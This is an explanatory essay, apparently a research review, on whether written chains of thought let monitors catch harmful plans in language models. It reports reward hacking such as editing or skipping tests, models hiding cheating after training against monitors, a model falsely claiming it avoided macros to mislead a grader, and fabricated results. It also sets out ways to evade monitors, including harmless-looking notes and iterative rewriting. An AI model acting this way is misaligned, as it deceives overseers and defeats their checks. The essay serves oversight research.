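A developer who sticks to written reasoning gives up little for now, but would give up much more if reinforcement learning worked well with vectors in a large model. Xiong and colleagues list about ten designs that feed vectors from one token to the next, most of them from 2026, so many researchers are working on the problem.

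A developer could also use a latent reasoner only in-house and train an ordinary model on the text it produces. The ordinary model would have low depth, but it might pick up skills it couldn't have learned by itself, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies disclose when they train models this way.

### Could a monitor decode the vectors?

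Defenders of latent reasoning can reply that an unreadable vector might be translated into words. The simplest tool for this is the logit lens, which applies the network's last operation to a vector from elsewhere in the model and lists the closest words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether this would work on Coconut's steps, and calculate Coconut's depth assuming it wouldn't. For 1,000 latent steps in the 60-layer model, that assumption gives a depth of 5.16 million, compared with 5,160 if every step were readable.

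Researchers have had some success decoding these vectors. Engels and colleagues (2026), who studied DiffusionGemma at Google DeepMind, argue that they can often tell what its vectors encode. Probes also recovered plans from the Sokoban network, but the researchers had correctly guessed how it stored them, and nothing in its training rewarded hiding them.

The logit lens converts a vector into a list of the nearest words, so it is likely to lose much of the information that makes passing vectors more useful than passing words. A more ambitious approach is to train a translator to predict the model's situation from a vector. But the translator could describe the request correctly and still miss the model's intent. It could output "asked to write secure code" both for a model that intends to do so and for one that intends to slip in a flaw.

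Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools like these can fully replace a chain of thought, and expect them to work less well as models grow. They think latent reasoners may follow several lines of thought at once and use concepts that have no human names. The work on DiffusionGemma gives some reason to hope that this prediction is too pessimistic.

A developer who claims to have a working decoder could test it by translating each vector into words, turning the words back into a vector and letting the model carry on from there. If the model then did much worse on hard problems, the translation must have left out something it was using. If it did just as well, the words might contain everything that mattered, but they might also have become a private code. Sheffield and colleagues make this objection to natural language autoencoders, networks that learn to describe activations in text that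 another network can use to rebuild them. An inspector would therefore also need to paraphrase the translation, check that the model still reached the same answers, and plant harmful plans to see whether a monitor could find them. Until a decoder passes all of these tests, a writing rule should treat the vectors as unreadable and count every step towards the depth cap.

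## Checking whether the written reasoning reveals the real plan

The third premise of the argument for the writing rule is that a model's written reasoning reveals what it is planning. Unless it does, the writing protects nobody, even if the developer avoids vectors and the model has to write down any long piece of reasoning. Researchers have tested the premise by planting hints, scoring monitors, and comparing what a model writes with what its activations contain.

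### Accurate text and useful text

A chain of thought can have faithfulness without monitorability, and vice versa. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually determined the output, and monitorability is the degree to which an observer can use it to predict or detect a behaviour of interest.

The van's written search was faithful because its scores decided the route, but a dispatcher who doesn't know the town can't use it to spot the footbridge.

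Suppose a coding model can't get its program to pass a test. It is about to delete the test because that is the quickest way to finish, but it writes "this test is out of date, so I'll remove it". The stated reason is false, so the text is unfaithful. A monitor can still detect the planned deletion from the text and hold the change until someone checks it.

A rule requiring written reasoning needs that reasoning to be monitorable, meaning that a monitor can use it to detect the behaviour of concern. Faithfulness, or how accurately the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, matters mostly because a faithful text is more likely to reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Even then, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), the monitor must be capable enough, must not collude with the model and must not be misled by a rationalization, which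 can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from AISI, the UK government's testers, uses a wider definition, counting a system as monitorable if people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. A model that writes nothing useful could meet that definition because its actions are easy to check, so anyone writing a rule should specify which definition they mean.

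### What the hint experiments found

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in multiple-choice prompts, such as by making (A) the right answer to every worked example. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues, as Dhoot, Hao and Roe recount in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). Those models had no special training to reason at length.

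Anthropic tried the same idea on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025):

1. The researchers ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. If the model switches to that option, they count it as having used the hint.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints.

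In a later test on openly available models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when a hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it in 11.8% of cases. That is a lower rate than in Anthropic's test, but the models and hints differed, so it doesn't show that models have improved. When the reasoning acknowledged a hint, the answer shown to the user left it out 55.4% of the time, while only 0.5% of answers mentioned a hint that the reasoning had omitted. A monitor therefore needs to see the chain of thought itself, and a developer who gives an outside inspector only the final answers withholds most of the evidence.

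The hint experiments may understate how informative the written reasoning is. Exame describes a July paper by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For example, a model that has seen a hint for option C might examine C first and accept a weak argument for it. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint were rated faithful by other measures.

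Hints also differ from plans, because a hint influences the model, while a plan is something the model works out. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) separates studies of the two and classes most hint experiments as tests of implicit influence. If an applicant's name sways a model that decides on loans, the chain of thought may never mention the name, and requiring written reasoning would do little about that influence. But a model that is bad at reporting such influences can still have to write down a long plan.

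### Harder hints leave a trace

When the prompt contains a simple hint that gives the answer, the model can pick that answer in a single forward pass, so its chain of thought doesn't have to include the real reason. Emmons and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, call this use of the chain of thought "rationalization", as opposed to "computation", where the model can't reach its answer without writing out the steps.

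One experiment gave Gemini models hard science questions with one of two kinds of hint. The simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag near the question. The complex hint gave a rule that the model had to work out first, such as taking the remainder when 17 × 23 + 6 is divided by 4 and choosing the option with that number (option 1). The models often followed simple hints without saying so. They followed complex hints barely more often than chance would explain, and when they did, they often wrote out the calculation.

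Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly without help, and measured how often it followed a hint silently:

silent following = share of questions where the model takes the hinted answer without mentioning the hint − share where it picks that answer with no hint

If a model picks the hinted answer on 24 of 60 questions without mentioning the hint, and would have picked it on 3 of 60 without the hint, the difference is 40% − 5% = 35 percentage points.

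With simple hints, the figure ranged from 3 points for two openly available models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to about 5 points for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest figure, 17 points, though Dhoot and colleagues tested it with a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always said so.

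This is good evidence that concealment gets harder when the task needs written reasoning. In his November talk, Korbak also cited research from METR and Google DeepMind in which faithfulness rose with difficulty. But part of the drop has another possible explanation. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't work it out, or because having to spell out what it is doing makes it less willing to use the hint. The experiment can't separate these two causes, and only the first would restrain a model determined to cheat.

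The models may also have had less reason to take shortcuts than a model in real use. When Dhoot and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions it couldn't answer, it followed complex hints about twice as often. The agents in July's ExploitGym tests began looking for ways to cheat when they were stuck.

The model that follows hints most often may not be the one that conceals this most. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints more than any other model but was about average at concealing them. GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often but concealed them the most. For monitoring, the concealment rate matters more than the rate of following hints. For example, a model that cheated on 30% of tasks and hid 90% of those cases would have hidden cheating in 27% of its tasks, compared with 20% for a model that cheated on 80% and hid 25% of those cases.

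Models also differ in when they need to write out their reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much each model's accuracy at working out a hint improved when it could reason in text. On multiplying large numbers, accuracy improved by 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5 but by no more than 12 for Opus 4.8, which could do most of the multiplication in its activations. Most models could solve the logic puzzles without writing, but gpt-oss-120b could not. A developer therefore can't use another company's test results to show that its own model has to write down dangerous reasoning.

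Models mostly wrote out the calculation even when they could have done it silently. The rate of silently following a hint did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and hint type. But nobody had told the models to hide anything, so this looks like habit, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that training against a monitor could remove it. They also checked only whether the models wrote the calculation down, not whether a monitor could have understood it.

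### Scoring the monitor

A hint experiment shows whether a particular fact appears in the text. To judge a writing rule, evaluators need to know whether a monitor that reads the text reaches the right verdict. Guan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built the evaluations behind the company's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, which use three types of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
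- Process tests ask the monitor how the model reached its answer.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor about some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The score multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and doesn't flag 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, because one of the two shares is 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if only one case in 100 is bad, a monitor that flags nothing is right 99% of the time.

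A monitor can score well and still be unusable. The monitor that scored 0.72 would raise 4,000 false alarms on 20,000 innocent agents. A rule should therefore set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms.

Evaluators running intervention tests also can't see whether a hint caused a particular answer. Suppose a model picks option C in 20% of attempts without a hint and 60% with one. Of the 60 C answers in every 100 hinted attempts, about 20 would have happened anyway. An accurate chain of thought wouldn't attribute those 20 to the hint, so an evaluator who counts every C as influenced would wrongly conclude that the monitor missed a third of the cases. Running each question many times shows how large this error is on average, but not which answers it affects.

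OpenAI found that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that, in the company's research, a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. A developer could use it for risky work, such as changes to the developer's own security systems, and use the terser model elsewhere.

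An average detection rate can also hide failures in the cases that required written reasoning is meant to catch. Brodsky's Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. The research appears to be *A False Average* (2026), which examined AI agents that cheated on their tasks. In about 77% of the cases, the agent's commands revealed the cheating. In the other 23%, a monitor needed the reasoning to detect the cheating, and it missed nearly all of these cases when the reasoning looked innocent. A monitor that caught every case in the larger group and none in the smaller would still have a detection rate of about 77%, even though reading the reasoning had not helped. Evaluators should therefore report detection rates for the two groups separately.

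Reading the reasoning can even make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame describes a simulation by UK AISI in which one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or explained the result, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The reasoning may have made otherwise suspicious actions look justified. UK AISI also warns that models from the same family may have the same blind spots.

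Other research has found cases where the reasoning exposed problems that the actions didn't, so hiding it from monitors would be a poor remedy. A developer could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the whole record, and investigate if either raises an alarm. A problem would then go unnoticed only if both monitors missed it, which could happen at most 19% of the time in the UK simulation. Staff would have more false alarms to check.

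A model's score applies only to that model, so a result from last year's model can't support this year's release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on UK AISI's testing, that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### The notebook objection

When OpenAI found that its models couldn't hide difficult maths from a monitor, it suggested that evasion might be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no chain of thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in September 2026 that a task can require written reasoning without requiring any incriminating reasoning. For example, someone plotting a revolution can make good use of a notebook that the secret police read, by writing down train times and food prices without mentioning the revolution.

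A model that wanted to get a flaw past its reviewers might write down which files each reviewer covers, who is away next week and which parts of the code have few tests. A model scheduling honest reviews would write the same notes. The first model would leave out only its purpose, which it could remember with very little computation.

Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI's conclusion doesn't follow. Hard maths is difficult to disguise in the chain of thought, because the steps are obviously maths and unrelated to the programming job. But many useful facts about a workplace look harmless in any context, so a model could write them down without arousing suspicion. A test that switches the chain of thought off entirely therefore underestimates what a model can do without revealing its plan.

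A model planning to get a flaw past reviewers can list the reviewers in its written reasoning without revealing the plan. But if it has to reason at length about whether one of them would notice the flaw, it has to write about the flaw. It can keep that reasoning hidden only if the reasoning is short enough to do in its activations. A plan therefore escapes a monitor only if its harmful parts need little reasoning and whatever the model has to write down looks harmless.

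Evaluators could look for plans of this kind by checking for notes that the task doesn't call for. For example, a model fixing a spelling mistake has no reason to record who is on holiday. Evaluators could also delete a suspicious note, let the model continue and see whether it acts differently. A change in behavior wouldn't reveal the note's purpose, but it would show that the model was using the note. If a note turns out to matter and nobody can explain why, the obvious place to look for its purpose is the model's activations.

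### Translating activations into English

A natural language autoencoder, the kind of decoder mentioned earlier for vectors, can also describe the activations of an ordinary transformer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe Anthropic's version. It has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study:

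1. The verbalizer receives one vector of activations, from a single layer at a single token, and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

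fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vector / average squared error from always guessing the mean vector)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's decoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions left out a fair amount of what the vectors contained.

That reward does not require readable English. In early runs that began from plain copies, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries Claude had written, which made the verbalizer tend to write understandable descriptions.

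Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the researchers used the finished decoder to check whether the model recognised when it was being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from the model's response in each record, and counted the record as showing awareness if the decoder's description of any of those tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of records showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

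In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer named Kyle was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him, and in the record the researchers examined, it wrote nothing about being tested. The decoder's description, however, included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In an OpenAI study reported by Exame, six other models did write down such suspicions, in between 57% and 83.7% of attempts at one test.

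Another finding is closer to hidden planning. In training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The text contained no mention of a grader, but the decoder's descriptions referred to one and described the added line as a way to mislead it. A monitor could have caught this by reading the program, which contained the macro, but the decoder provided evidence of why the model had added the line.

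### How far to trust the translation

Nobody can directly check a decoder's readings against what a model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings changed when they should. Readings of test awareness were more common in tests than in ordinary use. They rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. In each of the eleven evaluations, rewriting the test questions to sound more realistic either reduced these readings or left them unchanged.

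These checks support the claim that the decoder responds to something related to testing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is critical of the method, accepts that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. That doesn't show that the model held the belief in the description. The percentages are also rough. In ordinary coding sessions, the decoder's descriptions indicated awareness in 2 of 50 records, or 4%, which the researchers treated as the background level. With so few records, the true level could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% in an evaluation is weak evidence.

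The decoder makes many false statements. The Decoder's article *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the decoder's descriptions got general topics right about 64% of the time, but specific details such as quotes and numbers only 24% of the time. Researchers could check these statements against the text the model had read, but they can't check statements about the model's intentions this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to statements that recur over several neighbouring tokens, which were more often true.

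A description can also allow good reconstruction without explaining anything, just as a library shelf mark identifies one book among thousands but reveals almost nothing about its argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related decoder whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes classified the same activations better.

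Sheffield and colleagues fear that the verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests for this by giving the descriptions to a second reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbalizer. If the second one does much worse, the wording had a meaning that only the original pair shared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French, and the scores dropped only slightly. That is good evidence against an elaborate code in those decoders, but each new decoder needs the same tests.

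*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence that decoders do more than guess from the nearby text. It used models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The decoders had trained only on the original models, before those models learned to keep a secret, and they named the word at between 14% and 27% of the positions in the text. An inspector who didn't already know the word would still have to pick it out from everything else in the decoders' descriptions, and a single word is much simpler than a plan.

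A more realistic test is whether a decoder can tell when a model knows it is being untruthful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the openly available model Qwen clerical jobs that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where Qwen made up a result and didn't admit it. The researchers then checked whether the decoder's descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". This is one of the most relevant tests anyone has tried for a writing rule, but it isn't reliable yet. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use it to compare decoders.

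Decoders have helped with whole investigations, but not often. Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored it and to conceal this, then asked AI agents to find out what was wrong. The Decoder reports that agents with the decoder and no access to the training data found the underlying cause in 12% of attempts. With other tools, they almost never did. A 12% success rate would be useful to an inspector who can make many attempts and verify a correct answer, but an inspector would learn very little from a single failed attempt.

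Compute limits how much of a record anyone can check. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token record would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer records impractical to read in full, and many of the records from July ran to millions of tokens. Sampling takes less compute, but if the revealing part of a record makes up 1% of its tokens, 50 random picks will miss it about 60% of the time. In the blackmail scenario, the decoder reported awareness less often than the model wrote it down, apparently because sampling missed the relevant tokens, though even tokens right beside the written admission didn't always reveal it.

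For now, a decoder is most useful for deciding what to investigate. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the decoder's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. Researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. An inspector could use a decoder the same way when a chain of thought contains a note that nobody can explain. The inspector would use it to read the tokens just before the model used the note, then test any explanation by other means.

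## Training a model without pushing its reasoning out of view

The fifth premise of the argument for the writing rule is that training and competition don't undo the other four. Training could undo them unintentionally. A developer might start with a model that writes its plans in plain English and, without changing the architecture, end up with one that doesn't.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's chain of thought even when the grader scores only the answer. The model makes several attempts at a task, and the grader (a program or another model) scores each one. Training then adjusts the weights to make every token of the high-scoring attempts more likely, including the tokens of the chain of thought. As a result, any style of reasoning that tends to come before a high score will spread.

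### When a monitor's verdict enters the reward

Penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought is the most direct way to push its reasoning out of view. Suppose a coding model makes 100 attempts at a hard task. It solves the task honestly in 30, cheats openly in its chain of thought in 60, cheats without mentioning it in 2 and fails in 8. If the developer rewards every attempt that passes the tests, 92 earn the reward, and most of those are open cheating. If the developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor flags the chain of thought, only 32 earn it, and 30 of those are honest. However, silent cheating still earns the same reward as honest work, even on tasks the model can't solve, so it may become common with more training.

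*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes in full the OpenAI experiment mentioned earlier, in which penalised models hid their intent. OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time on coding tasks, and the model had found two tricks that worked on almost all of them. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. The researchers first had GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitor the model without influencing its reward. They could find both tricks afterwards with a simple text search, so they knew how many cases the monitor should have caught.

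| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor missed 5 in 100 cases when it read the chain of thought, down from 40 when it did not. It also found rarer tricks, such as extracting the expected answers from the test files. But its 95% detection rate applies only to two crude tricks that a text search can find, and nobody can calculate the rate for undiscovered tricks.

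In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once they undid the edits. A model rewarded only for passing cheated more and more, and wrote in its chain of thought that it was doing so. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of the cheating. The researchers then trained another model, rewarding it only if it passed the tests without triggering this monitor.

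The second model produced more honest solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. In a typical record, the model considers a few sensible fixes, plans to double-check some functions, and then edits a test so that it always passes.

Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only as a filter, drawing up to 32 solutions from an ordinary model and keeping the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the filtered model produced fewer honest solutions than the model trained against the monitor, and cheated at least as often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating rose quickly in the model trained against the monitor but stayed low in the filtered model. By the midpoint, the ordinary model often couldn't produce an acceptable solution in 32 tries, which is inconvenient but alerts the developer to a problem.

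In principle, a developer could train against the monitor and stop before the turning point. Baker and colleagues could see that point because they had built tasks on which cheating was easy to verify. Cheating is harder to verify on most real tasks, so a drop in alarms could mean that the model is cheating less or hiding it better. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) makes this point in its title.

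The experiment is limited because editing a test takes hardly any planning and the monitor couldn't see the edits. Baker and colleagues expect complex cheating to be harder to hide, because the model may need to reason about it explicitly. They showed that training can remove the habit of writing down bad intentions, but not that it can remove the need for written reasoning when a model depends on it.

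*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) finds that strong signals from a monitor can suppress cheating, but are more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor when they dominate the reward. Easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor. A developer may therefore gain more by removing impossible tasks than by making the monitor stricter.

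### How grading the answer changes the reasoning

Drori and colleagues (2025) found that a model's reasoning can become less revealing even under the obvious remedy, which is to hide the chain of thought from the grader and score only the answer. This effect, called spillover, can happen in two ways.

The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. A model that learns never to mention a product's defects to customers may also stop mentioning them in its reasoning.

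The second way works even if the model keeps its reasoning and its answers apart. An answer depends on the reasoning before it, so a model that has just written about a defect is more likely to reveal it in the answer. Suppose this happens in 30% of attempts when the reasoning mentions the defect and 5% when it doesn't, and a grader who reads only the answers rejects every one that reveals it. If the two kinds of reasoning start out equally common and each round of training keeps only the accepted attempts, reasoning that doesn't mention the defect makes up 58% of the total after one round and 82% after five.

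*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hadida and colleagues in which a model learned to hide its reasoning through training that graded only its outputs, and then also hid it on tasks it hadn't trained on. A developer therefore can't contain the problem by limiting strict grading of answers to a few tasks.

Fixing the training tasks may also slightly push a model's reasoning out of view. OpenAI used its monitor's alarms to decide which faulty tasks to repair. If some cheating never shows up in the chain of thought, the faults behind it stay in place and training keeps rewarding it. Baker and colleagues hadn't seen evidence of this effect, and repairing known faults still seems better than leaving them.

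### Length penalties and drifting vocabulary

To save money, developers often penalise long chains of thought. The model then leaves out text it doesn't need to reach the answer, which may include text a monitor needs. For example, it can answer correctly without writing down why it rejected a safer option. A length penalty also rewards the model for doing more of its reasoning in its activations instead of in writing.

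Anwar and colleagues measured the damage on GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, after 200 steps of training with a length penalty. Another model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility. The two ratings gave one score:

monitorability score = √(coverage × legibility)

A complete but barely legible text, rated 4 for completeness and 1 for legibility, would score 2. On hard science questions, the average chain of thought shrank by two-thirds, from about 71 sentences to 24, while the average score fell by about 8%, from 3.79 to 3.48. On competition maths, the score fell by about 6%.

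These losses are small, but the questions gave the model no reason to misbehave. The ratings measure whether a reader could follow the model's reasoning to its answer, not whether a monitor could catch a harmful plan.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make a model easier to monitor without anyone aiming for it. But letting the model write more during training could reduce this gain even when it improved performance, and training on very hard tasks produced almost no gain.

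Reinforcement learning can also change what the words in a model's chain of thought mean. Pretraining gives them their ordinary meanings, but rewarding correct answers does nothing to preserve those meanings. If an odd abbreviation appears often in successful attempts, training makes it more common. Baker and colleagues think enough of this training might produce a language that a monitor can't read. GPT-5 has already written some gibberish in its chain of thought, though odd text doesn't necessarily contain any reasoning.

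Developers can test whether a model's written reasoning carries private meanings by replacing it with a paraphrase. Anthropic did this on maths problems, as described in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model did just as well with the paraphrase, so it wasn't relying on private meanings there. Developers would need to repeat the test on long tasks with tools, where a private shorthand would have more time to develop and be more useful.

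### Text that describes the monitor

A model may also learn from its training documents to hide its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026), who trained GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of invented documents. The first set taught it to conceal product defects from customers. The second said that a monitor reads chains of thought and that the model would face shutdown if the monitor detected reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and no grader scored the chain of thought.

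Afterwards the model explicitly denied the defect in 55.6% of its attempts, up from 0.7%, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. The model apparently inferred from the description that it should write less about what it was doing.

This doesn't show that ordinary web pages about monitoring have the same effect. The researchers planted both the motive to deceive and the threat, and concentrated them in a short period of extra training. In pretraining, such pages would make up a tiny fraction of the text. Comparing models trained with and without these pages would give developers a better basis for deciding whether to filter them out.

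### Whether a model can hide its reasoning on purpose

CoT controllability is a model's ability to shape its chain of thought when instructed while still doing the task. It matters because a model would have to control what it writes to evade a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability.

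The test has over 13,000 tasks. Each combines an ordinary problem, such as a science question or a coding job, with one instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to avoid certain keywords, write only in lowercase or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of attempts in which the model follows the instruction in its chain of thought.

OpenAI tested 13 models, all older than Astra, and their scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often noticed that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. A model scoring 15.4% would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of obeying such an instruction five times in a row, if the attempts were independent.

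Larger models scored somewhat higher. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered scores, and one small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during its training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. The researchers used software to search for prompts that gave the models more control, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

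These results are reassuring about a model that decides mid-task to disguise its reasoning, but less so about a habit that training has already instilled. Training had made Baker and colleagues' second model routinely leave its cheating out of the chain of thought without being told to. That model might still have failed to write in lowercase on request. Leaving out one revealing sentence may also be easier than controlling the form of every sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that its test may overestimate or underestimate controllability, and that low controllability alone doesn't guarantee monitorability.

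### When graders saw the reasoning by mistake

Developers have accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders several times. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and engineering. In some cases the code included preference models, which score responses by how good they seem. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

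Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents of this kind at Anthropic. In the first, graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to prevent this. In the second, a separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training.

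Anthropic says it is uncertain how much the 8% changed Mythos Preview, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason out of view or keep secrets. The company doesn't treat the model's written reasoning as a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general. It claims only that if the text leaves something out, the model probably isn't getting the benefit of reasoning about it step by step in writing. A writing rule needs something close to this claim, although the notebook objection still applies to notes that look harmless.

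Redwood Research thinks simple checks would have prevented most of this. Reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received would have left about a 0.02% chance of missing an error that affected 8% of examples. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of finding an error that affected 0.01% of examples. To find rarer errors, a developer can change the chain of thought, keep the rest of the record the same and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

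OpenAI built an automated system to detect accidental grading of the chain of thought and found cases in its own past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the damage was unlikely to be substantial, because seeing the chain of thought hadn't measurably changed the grader's scores and the models' results on the monitorability measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al.) had stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got a similar result.

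Redwood's reviewer found this moderately strong evidence and said it removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. But a rare effect could still have gone unnoticed. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those, the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in a million, too few to change an average score. Training might still have taught the model to stop mentioning it, because large developers use so much reinforcement learning that even this tiny share may be more than most published experiments use in total.

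In that case a monitor would probably still catch the model preparing a harmful action, but the developer would have lost an early sign that the model had a bad aim. The reviewer puts the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

Accidental grading may not be the main problem. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mostly because of spillover. Anthropic's models don't separate thinking from answering very strongly, and sometimes think in the answer, where graders are supposed to look. He also suspects that such training mostly changes what models tend to write, not what they have to write. This is an informed guess, and nobody has tested it by training the same model both ways.

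### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The simplest countermeasure is a commitment never to reward or penalise the chain of thought. OpenAI has made this commitment for its most advanced models. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer who makes it gives up whatever improvement could have come from training on the reasoning. They call this loss a monitorability tax.

An exercise by Anthropic suggests why avoiding training against a monitor is worth the drawbacks. The company took records of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to avoid detection. With one try, the model lowered the detection rates, but every kind of cheating would still have registered as a severe problem. Anthropic then allowed up to 50 edits and let the model see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. This time, about 40% of the kinds of cheating would no longer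 have registered as severe. Training against a monitor gives a model similar feedback over far more attempts.

Anthropic says it doesn't train against these monitors. When one of them finds a problem, staff look for the cause, build a separate test that reproduces the problem, and write new training material that differs from both. The original monitor isn't used in the fix, so its later results remain informative. A rule requiring written reasoning could sensibly require this process, along with a check that changing the chain of thought doesn't change the reward. Developers should run that check on every training task and disclose the failures.

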